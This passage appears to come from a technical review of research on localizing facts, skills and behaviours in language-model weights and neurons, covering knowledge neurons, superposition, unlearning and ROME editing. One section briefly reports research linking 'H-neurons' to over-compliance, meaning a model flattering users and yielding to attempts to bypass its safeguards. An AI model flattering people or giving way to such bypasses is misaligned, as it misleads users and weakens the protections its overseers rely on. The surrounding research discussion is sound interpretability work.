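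But the neuron does not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Switching it off also made "scattered" significantly less likely. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, but "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. Words such as "any", "all" and "unified" showed weaker effects of the same kind. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to which words tend to occur together, and that this only partly coincides with grammar. On this account, the set serves one function that extends beyond agreement, so it fails exclusiveness because its label is wrong.

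The located neurons also play only a small part in determining the word. Switching them off lowered BERT's accuracy on sentence pairs from 100% to 94.8%, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three variants of the task. The probabilities shifted, but rarely enough to change the model's preference.

#### Whether facts and grammar share a mechanism

Niu and colleagues also compared how well grammar and facts localise. One measure was how consistently the same neurons recur across prompts, given as the recurrence threshold that leaves two to five neurons. This threshold averaged 62% to 78% for six patterns of determiner-noun agreement and 52% to 81% for six factual relations. The neurons for both grammar and facts were in the top layers. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may therefore handle both.

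The comparison undermines the idea that the search finds something peculiar to facts, but it is weaker evidence of a common mechanism, because two sets can sit in the same layer without sharing any neurons. The set sizes are also similar partly because the threshold is adjustable. To avoid this problem, the team added a threshold-free measure of how similar all neurons' scores are across prompts, which also gave comparable values. A direct test would switch off the neurons for agreement and measure recall of facts, then do the reverse.

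The plural neuron's function was broader than a rule of grammar, but in the team's tests of ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one MLP matrix to change a fact, the edits changed something narrower than a fact. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT2-XL, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it named a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, but still named a dentist for "tooth pain". The team proposes instead that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which need not match the categories that researchers search for.

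### Single facts and whole capabilities

A set may also lack specificity because the search targets something too small. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that individual facts have no location of their own, while capabilities such as mathematics do.

Their first argument against localized facts uses paraphrases. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each one four times, and located parameters in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, separately for each of the five versions. If a set belonged to the fact, it should hardly depend on the wording. They tested the search for knowledge neurons, the method that ROME uses to choose layers, and a method that finds a circuit for each fact. The paper matches results to methods differently in two places, but the average overlap between paraphrases is at most 37.3% in both versions.

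This shows that a set located from one prompt depends heavily on the prompt's wording. That dependence is less of a problem for the sets Dai and colleagues published, because they filtered out neurons that depend on the wording.

As a control, Huang and colleagues also compared the knowledge neurons with an equal number of random neurons. They doubled or zeroed the activations in each group and counted how often the probability of the correct answer rose or fell.

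| Intervention in GPT-J | Answer became more likely | Answer became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Located neurons doubled | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Random neurons doubled | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| Located neurons set to zero | 27.4% | 72.4% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 17.6% | 82.6% |

Setting random neurons to zero lowered the probability more often than doing the same to the located ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the intervention can't validate the located set. However, the table records only the direction of each change, so a random set that lowers a probability slightly counts as much as a located set that halves it. Dai and colleagues had measured the size of the drop in BERT and found it far larger for knowledge neurons than for their comparison neurons. The two results are compatible, and the size of the drop is the better measure of whether a neuron matters.

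#### Neurons common to a dataset

For capabilities, Huang and colleagues first compared 1,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for the answer to a sum such as 1+1, and the other asked for Python code for the same sum. On average, 15.6% of neurons responded to both prompts in a pair. 7.3% responded to every prompt that asked for an answer, and 8.6% responded to every prompt that asked for code. They infer that particular parameters correspond to what a set of prompts has in common.

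The inference needs a comparison with unrelated prompts, such as requests for a recipe, because parts of the network that process all text would produce the same pattern.

They then built a method that averages the knowledge-neuron score over a dataset and keeps the neurons whose average is far from the rest. To check the method, they split each dataset in half and located a set of neurons from each half. For GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, the two sets in Llama2-7B contained about 0.14% of the MLP neurons and overlapped by 96.42%. Across three models and five datasets of mathematics, programming and sentiment, the overlap ranged from 84% to 98%.

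Such high agreement rules out a chance selection. But part of the contrast with single facts must come from averaging, because each half of GSM8K supplied 800 problems and each fact only one prompt at a time. Agreement between halves also measures stability, which a set can have without being exclusive. For example, a method that returned the same few outlier neurons for every dataset would score 100%. Huang and colleagues report that further experiments across datasets confirm that these neurons carry capabilities and can improve performance, but such an improvement would not show that the neurons serve only that capability.

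### Social reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not open it. A language model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam thinks is in it. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Jamba families for the weights this ability depends on.

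They ranked weights by Fisher information on such stories and replaced the most sensitive ones with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Performance on the stories fell, but perplexity on ordinary text also rose significantly, so the unfiltered set failed its first control.

To remove the overlap, they ranked the weights a second time on C4, a large collection of web text, and subtracted the ones that mattered there:

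$$m'' = m \odot (1 - m')$$

Here $m$ marks the weights most sensitive to the stories, $m'$ marks those most sensitive to web text, and $m''$ is the filtered set. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, substantially lowered performance on the stories but only marginally changed perplexity. Random changes had no such effect.

This is a strong result by the standards of most localization studies, since the set passed both a general control and a random-set control. But two further tests revealed other damage. The altered models became much worse at repeating a sequence of tokens, especially a long one, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Wu and colleagues note that the largest MMLU losses were in subjects related to theory of mind, such as business ethics. The losses elsewhere still mean the set is not exclusive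 to social reasoning.

#### A mechanism unrelated to beliefs

Their explanation of the damage involves how these models represent word order. Most of them use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position $p$, the angle for the pair of coordinates numbered $m$ (here an index, not the mask) is

$$\theta(p, m) = p\left(\frac{1}{50000}\right)^{2m/d_h}$$

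where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the attention head. Because both the query and the key rotate, their match depends on the distance between the two tokens. The first pair turns by one radian per token and the later ones turn more and more slowly. In a head with 128 dimensions, over 1,000 tokens, the first pair makes about 159 full turns and the last turns by about 1.4 degrees. The slow pairs tend to have the largest activations, perhaps because they can carry information over long distances with little distortion.

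Wu and colleagues found that the sensitive weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ line up with these dominant pairs. They trace the consequences in three steps:

1. In the intact model, queries are nearly at right angles to most keys, which gives scores close to zero. The key of the marker at the start of the text is the exception. Its angle to the queries is smaller, so its score is high and it attracts much of the attention. Researchers call this an attention sink, a place where a head can leave attention that it does not need elsewhere.
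2. Altering the sensitive weights turns that key towards a right angle with the queries, and its score drops.
3. The proportions of attention must still add up to one, so the attention that the marker loses moves to other tokens. The head then mixes in information from words that have nothing to do with the current one.

This account does not involve beliefs. Both following a story about Sam's bag and repeating a sequence require the model to track which word appeared where, so damage to its handling of position would harm both. Most plausibly, the set helps the model use context in general, and performance on false-belief stories is unusually sensitive to its loss.

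Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use RoPE, fits this explanation. The team found no set of weights whose alteration clearly harmed its performance on the stories, and its scores improved when weights were altered. Jamba also differs from the other models in architecture, so this comparison alone can't show that RoPE is the reason.

Two features of the experiment also made the random-set control easier to pass. The team tried several set sizes for each model and reported the one that most reduced theory-of-mind performance. The altered weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were significantly larger than those in other matrices, and overwriting a large weight with an average changes it more than overwriting a small one. A fairer control would use random weights of the same magnitude from the same matrices.

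#### What filtering can achieve

Excluding general-purpose parameters from a located set is the most direct response to the objection that such sets serve all behaviour. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ et al., 2024) does this for mathematics by filtering out parameters that also matter for general language. Skill Path applies a related idea to circuits, aiming to remove effects unrelated to the skill.

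In the theory of mind results, filtering removed the harm to perplexity, but the filtered set still contained weights needed for copying a long sequence exactly, because ordinary web text rarely depends on that ability. Filtering a mathematics set against general language would leave the same kind of gap, since parameters needed for both arithmetic and logic puzzles or programming might hardly affect general text. A filtered set is exclusive only relative to the abilities covered by the filter's comparison data, so the control tasks should include abilities that those data do not cover.

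### Safety and hallucination

Some localization claims concern how a model behaves across many tasks. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons restored 90% of its safe behaviour, according to the summary in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 paper also found that these neurons overlapped significantly with neurons for helpfulness, although the shared neurons had different activation patterns for the two traits.

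That difference is useful for intervening on activations, because the same neuron can be given one value in a dangerous conversation and another in a harmless one. Changing parameters doesn't allow this, because the neuron uses the same weights in both conversations. Altering those weights to make the model safer will also change what the neuron contributes to helpful responses.

Cavus and colleagues re-examined "H-neurons", which Gao and colleagues had linked in 2025 to hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. Gao and colleagues had already given these neurons several roles, since they described a general tendency to over-comply that also makes a model flatter its users and give in to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

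The re-examination tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from web searches (NQ-Open). The team asked each question ten times, labelled it faithful if all ten answers were right and hallucinated if none was, and discarded questions with mixed results. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the contributions of all 348,160 MLP neurons, with a penalty that sets most neurons' coefficients to zero. Between two and nine neurons kept nonzero coefficients, depending on the model and dataset.

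These few neurons predicted hallucination well on BioASQ. In Gemma, a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scored higher than a faithful one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 81% on TriviaQA and 63% on NQ-Open.

#### Other neurons with the same signal

Much of the study concerns whether the selected set of neurons is unique. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and drop the others. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. Under a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked near the top. Resampling the training data also changed the selection considerably.

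The sets also differed between datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a classifier trained on TriviaQA predicted hallucination on BioASQ with a score of 0.87. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and each search finds a few of them.

#### The effect of switching them off

To test whether the neurons influence answers, the team set their activations to zero or doubled them, and also intervened on random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

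| Model and dataset | Neurons | Intact | Set to zero | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the located neurons have a small but real causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce. Their random-neuron control supports this conclusion less than they suggest. On TriviaQA, intervening on the located neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On BioASQ, intervening on random neurons moved accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as far as setting the located neurons to zero and in the opposite direction. The significance test compares the altered model with the intact one, so it does not establish that located neurons differ from random ones.

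If these neurons produced hallucinations, switching them off should have made the answers more accurate. Instead, accuracy fell both when the team switched them off and when it doubled their activations. The classifier may have selected some neurons because they are active during *correct* answers, which would explain the loss from switching them off. General damage to the model would explain both losses.

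No control task rules that out. The team did not measure other abilities after the intervention, for example with MMLU, and they call such measurements the most important next step for anyone who intends to intervene on these neurons. Their results are strong evidence against uniqueness, but they did not test exclusiveness.

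## Superposition and the choice of unit

The spill-over from located neurons and weights could come from flaws in the search methods, which better methods would remove, or from how networks store information. Language models seem to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as "plural noun" or "inside a quotation") than their vectors have dimensions. If each feature has its own direction, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition.

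### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. Take three vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Every pair has a dot product of −0.5. The model stores features with strengths $a_1, a_2, a_3$ as the single vector $h = a_1f_1 + a_2f_2 + a_3f_3$, and reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $f_i$:

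$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the wanted signal and the sum is interference from the other features. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the output matches the original features exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, their readouts are each 0.5 instead of 1. A network can tolerate such errors when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens both occur on only 0.01% of them.

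Suppose a neuron writes into this space, and we increase one of its output weights so that it adds an extra 0.2 to one coordinate of $h$.

| Extra 0.2 added to | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

The three vectors add up to zero, so the readouts always do too, and no change to $h$ can move just one of them. The weights that read from the space have the same problem. If the detector for feature 1 has weights (1, 0) and training raises the first to 1.2, its response to feature 1 goes from 1 to 1.2, and its response to feature 2 goes from −0.5 to −0.6.

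This example is extreme because its space has so few dimensions. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold many more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so a change aimed at one feature may disturb each of the others only slightly.

### The argument that no subset isolates a skill

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, turn this into a general argument against localization. The three also worked on the gate account of circuit completeness and on *Navigating by Old Maps*, so they are partly criticising their own earlier approach. They write each row $W_j$ of a weight matrix as a mixture of feature directions:

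$$W_j = \sum_{a \in T} c_{j,a} f_a + \sum_{l \in G} c_{j,l} f_l$$

$T$ contains the features that the target skill needs, and $G$ contains all the others. They argue that the second sum is never zero when there are more features than dimensions, so training any selection of rows on the target skill will also change how the model handles general features.

This argument against perfect exclusiveness is plausible, but it depends mostly on the assumption that every row has some coupling to general features. In practice, the size of that coupling matters more than whether it exists. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute the benefits of restricted fine-tuning to the located weights responding mainly to the target features and the frozen ones almost exclusively to general features. If the division is that sharp, a located set might be exclusive enough for most purposes.

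The coefficients are also a poor measure of coupling, because superposition makes them ambiguous. In the example above, the row (1, 0) equals both $f_1$ and $-f_2 - f_3$, so the coefficients can couple the row to feature 1 alone or to only the other two features. The row's response to each feature (1, −0.5 and −0.5) has only one possible value.

#### How narrow training could cause damage

The theory also explains why fine-tuning on a narrow task harms other abilities. Features rarely occur together in varied text, so pre-training favours keeping their directions apart. In a narrow dataset, two features $a$ and $b$ that the task requires may almost always occur together. The model then loses little by merging them into one direction, $u = (f_a + f_b)/\sqrt2$, which frees space for other features.

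An error arises when ordinary text contains $a$ without $b$. If the two original directions were at right angles, the model measures $a$ along $u$ with strength 0.71 and reconstructs it as $0.71u$, which is half of $f_a$ plus half of $f_b$. Half of feature $b$ is then present even though $b$ is not in the text. Later layers pass this error on, and the prediction changes if the error raises a wrong token's score relative to the right token's by more than the right token's lead.

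#### Assumptions and experiments

All of this assumes that activations are sums of fixed feature directions and that each feature is rare. It also treats fine-tuning as minimising the error in reconstructing the model's features, whereas real training minimises the error in predicting tokens.

Chen and colleagues' boldest assumption is that each layer, approximated as a linear map, factorises exactly into two larger, hypothetical matrices of "virtual" weights. Each row of these matrices serves one feature, even though the rows of the real weight matrix each serve several. This lets them translate changes in weights into changes in features, but nobody has extracted such matrices from a language model. The assumption also weakens the case against localization, because exclusive units exist in the theory, although they are not individual weights or rows of the real network.

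Chen and colleagues propose AEGIS, a training loss for fine-tuning that penalises changes in the right token's lead over its competitors on general text. They test it on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 14 target tasks, and measure general ability as average accuracy on 44 benchmarks. They compare it with other fine-tuning methods, including one localization method, CLUE, which freezes half of the parameters.

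Freezing helped a little. General ability was higher with CLUE than with ordinary fine-tuning in 38 of the 42 combinations of model and task, and the average gain over all 42 was 0.7 points. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on school mathematics, a competing token newly overtook the right one on general data in 2.32 million cases with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.32 million with CLUE and 1.55 million with AEGIS.

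So freezing half of this model did almost nothing to prevent the kind of damage the theory describes. Shared weights could explain this, but CLUE could also have selected the wrong half, and there was no comparison with a random half. The success of AEGIS doesn't show which explanation is right, because a loss that directly penalises these shifts could reduce them whatever their cause. The experiments don't measure how strongly the located weights respond to general features or vary the amount of superposition, so they don't test the claim that no isolating subset exists.

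### Varying the entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the amount of sharing directly. Earlier studies had kept the model fixed and changed the data or the unlearning algorithm, which made it hard to attribute the results to the model's structure. Wybitul et al. trained six 254-million-parameter language models on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of it biology articles, and applied the same unlearning algorithms to each.

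To make the models differ, they used a training method that steers biology knowledge into a small, preselected part of the network. They applied it to each model for a different share of training: the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They compared the models' final-layer activations on biology and non-biology articles. By three measures, the two groups of activations were further apart in models trained this way for longer, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

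All three unlearning algorithms are meant to remove knowledge of biology while preserving other knowledge. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) trains the model to predict biology text worse and other text better. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains only on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes activations on biology text towards random directions while keeping activations on other text close to their original values.

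The team compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a 0.4 rise in loss on biology text. Loss on unrelated text rose less in the most disentangled models than in the model with no special training, and the table shows by how much.

| Algorithm | Reduction in damage to unrelated text | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | the models form two clearly separate groups |
| WDR | about 1.3 times | the standard errors overlap |
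| RMU | about 4 times | the damage was tiny in every model, and the 20% model also did well |

Wybitul and colleagues also tested text on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which the algorithms were not set up to protect. They found the same ordering with WGA and WDR but no clear pattern with RMU.

The WGA result in particular is good evidence that a model's structure affects the side effects of unlearning, but weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason. As the team acknowledges, the special training may have changed other properties of the models. The training was originally designed to concentrate knowledge in chosen weights, so biology may have been easier to remove because it was more localized, not because its activations overlapped less with those of other subjects. The team also trained only one model at each level, so the error bars reflect variation between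 unlearning runs and not between models.

Still, all six models had the same number of dimensions and were trained on the same text. The size of the network therefore doesn't determine the amount of damage, and a proof that some overlap must exist is little help in predicting how much damage an edit will do.

### Splitting weight matrices into subcomponents

Superposition is not the only reason why a weight might serve several skills. The skills could be separable, but along directions that don't line up with individual weights. A two-by-two matrix can illustrate this:

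$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the first part outputs (3, 3) and the second outputs zero. For the input (1, −1), the first part outputs zero and the second outputs (1, −1). Each part is complete and exclusive for its own input. But setting any one of the four original entries to zero changes the output for both inputs, so someone searching over individual weights would conclude that all four are used for both. On this view, located sets fail because researchers chose the wrong unit, and localization could still succeed with a better one.

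Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ responds to one input direction, $v_c$, and writes to one output direction, $u_c$. Training keeps the remainder, $\Delta$, small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so in principle the method can handle superposition.

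A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and the team uses ablations to choose among them. A second network gives each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. Multiplying the subcomponent by any factor from $g$ to 1 during training should hardly change the model's output, so a subcomponent can be partly or completely removed if its importance is 0 but has to stay if it is 1. Other terms in the training loss keep the importances low and make each subcomponent active on as few tokens as possible.

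Removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents must leave the output intact. There are too many combinations to try, so the team samples some at random and uses a search called adversarial ablation to find others that change the output as much as possible. This requirement is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output. The stricter test therefore counts both as important, while faithfulness tests tend to miss them.

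Like noising, however, it can miss a backup, because removing the backup makes no difference while the main part is present. Even a perfect decomposition of this kind could therefore omit redundant parts from the set for a given input.

#### What the decomposition found

The team trained the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model themselves and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were ever used, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Making half, twice or four times as many available did not change the number used, which suggests that the method doesn't produce extra subcomponents just because there is room for them. The subcomponents themselves could still differ between runs, though.

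Many of these components have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to an unclosed angle bracket. In the attention layers, most span several heads. For example, one pair in the second layer makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing its query half sharply reduces that attention. Locating this behaviour in a single head would capture only part of it.

Braun and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, first by removing everything else at once, then by adding random and adversarial ablations.

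| Search | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with all others removed | Probability after adversarial ablation of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything else at once | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Adds random and adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The set of six does very well by ordinary standards, since it predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model and also works for "The lady lost". But it omits the parts that suppress competing predictions, so removing some of the subcomponents outside the set can stop the model from predicting "her". Braun and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research that finds subnetworks by masking. Their example is strong evidence that a small faithful set can be misleading. The 150-part set isn't complete either, since adversarial ablation still lowers the probability of "her".

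#### Limits of the decomposition

The decomposition as a whole has the same weakness. When the model ran with only the subcomponents marked as important, its loss on ordinary text rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversarial search for harmful combinations of subcomponents to ablate produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal.

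Superposition may make it impossible to pass this test perfectly. For example, 1,000 unused subcomponents might each add a little interference to an output, +0.01 for half of them and −0.01 for the rest, so that the total is zero. Removing a random half would typically shift the output by about 0.16, but an adversary could shift it by 5 by removing all the positive ones. For this reason, Braun and colleagues accept that complete robustness is neither necessary nor desirable, but they have not settled how much is enough.

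Exclusiveness has received less attention. Some subcomponents are clearly shared. One that carries information about femaleness in the "princess" example is also active in scientific text, and the attention pair for recent tokens is active almost everywhere. The team didn't measure how much removing a located set damages a range of other skills.

The closest Braun and colleagues came was an edit to a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They redirected its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to do the same. An adapter trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between success and side effects than the edit, both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples did better than the edit near emoticons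 but worse elsewhere. Braun and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to have several dedicated subcomponents. The edit shows that changing a subcomponent can change a behaviour, but not that the subcomponent is exclusive to that behaviour.

### Transplanting weights between models

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the familiar units, heads and neurons, but changes the test. It addresses the problem that a component can be important during a run without containing the skill in its own weights. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a copied activation includes the contributions of earlier components.

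To avoid this, the team takes a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, gives both the same input, and copies one component's *weights* from the trained model into the base model. This resembles the grafting experiment of Panigrahi and colleagues, but it scores each head or neuron separately, and by its effect on an internal signal. To define that signal, they average the difference between the trained model's activations with and without an instruction, which gives a direction $v$. The similarity between a model's activations and $v$ is written $F$. The score of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over inputs:

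$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{base}^{\,c \leftarrow tuned}, x) - F(M_{base}, x)}{F(M_{tuned}, x) - F(M_{base}, x)}\right]$$

If the base model has a similarity of 0.2, the trained model 0.7 and the patched model 0.3, the component closes 20% of the gap. (These numbers are invented.)

The main experiments use three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and six checkable instructions, such as writing in all capitals or using no commas. For the capital-letters task, copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons supply the signal and the heads gather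 and route it. When they traced the heads' inputs backwards, they found many of the same early neurons, which supports this account.

The team also used the scores to combine a coding model with an instruction-following one, giving each model more weight in the components where it scored higher. The combined model followed 54.0% of instructions on the full benchmark, compared with 40.3% for a plain average of the two models.

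Testing every neuron takes about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, so the team also uses a gradient estimate that takes seconds. In the smallest model, 80% of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact top 1,000, but in the two larger models only about half were. Neuron sets found with the estimate in larger models may therefore omit many of the best candidates.

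Even an exact ranking wouldn't guarantee completeness. Weight patching is a form of denoising, so it can miss changes that only work together. Some early neurons seem to work collectively, since performance collapsed once enough of them were ablated, though no single one was responsible. Restoring the top 5% of components recovered a substantial part, but not all, of the instruction-following ability. Like grafting, weight patching can also only find what further training changed, so it misses the parts of the skill that the base model already had.

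Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons found for one instruction and tested all six instructions. The original instruction usually improved most, but others improved too, so the sets were not fully exclusive among these closely related tasks. They chose the six instructions because the signal directions for them were reliable, and did not test whether the neurons for one instruction also affect unrelated abilities such as arithmetic or factual recall.

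## Whether the located set is the best place to edit

To change a fact that a model has learned, researchers usually locate it from the model's activations and then edit the weights at that location. This assumes that the place where a fact has the strongest measurable effect is also the best place to change it. Most tests have found evidence against this assumption, but they measured different things, and one localization method made removal more robust.

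### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts only the subject of a sentence. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record every activation.
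2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

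They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

A restored activation also affects every later layer, so the team tested whether its effect depended on the later MLPs. They restored an activation while holding the MLPs at the same token to their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle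 MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so they did not claim that each fact has a unique location.

### Rank-one editing

Their editing method, ROME, changes one $W_{down}$ matrix, which it treats as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream there. The stored value is $Wk$, where $W$ is the transpose of $W_{down}$ and vectors are columns.

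To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first averages the subject's key over a set of short texts that end with "The Space Needle". This gives $k_*$. It then searches by gradient descent for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

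Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as required. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys tend to occur in ordinary text. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

The formula also determines the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose, to simplify, that $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$ is unaffected, but one with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change. An edit can therefore be quite specific even though the matrix holds many other facts, because their keys point in other directions. This means that a specific edit is not evidence that the matrix is exclusive to the edited fact.

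Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 facts, each with a false answer to insert. In the edited GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 100.0% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the edits were made through the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues, the false answer was more likely on the original prompt in only 28.7% of cases, slightly more than the 22.2% before editing.

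The researchers then edited at every layer. Edits generalised best to paraphrases around layer 18, near the peak of the tracing effect, and the researchers took this agreement to confirm that the facts are stored there. But both curves are averages over many facts, and they can agree even if a fact that traces to layer 20 is no easier to edit at layer 20 than a fact that traces to layer 5.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

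Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer as the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They used the token with the largest effect. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoration raises it to 0.47 (an invented value), the effect is 51%.

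They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible:

$$\frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at a layer and the score from editing that layer was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. If editing worked best where a fact is stored, the correlation should be positive.

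Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%, so tracing adds about 0.1 percentage points once the layer is known.

These figures overstate how much the choice of layer matters. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer's low score. The uniformly high scores at the other layers also leave little variation for tracing to predict, but tracing was a poor predictor on harder measures too. For paraphrases, the layer alone explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%.

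#### Other editing problems

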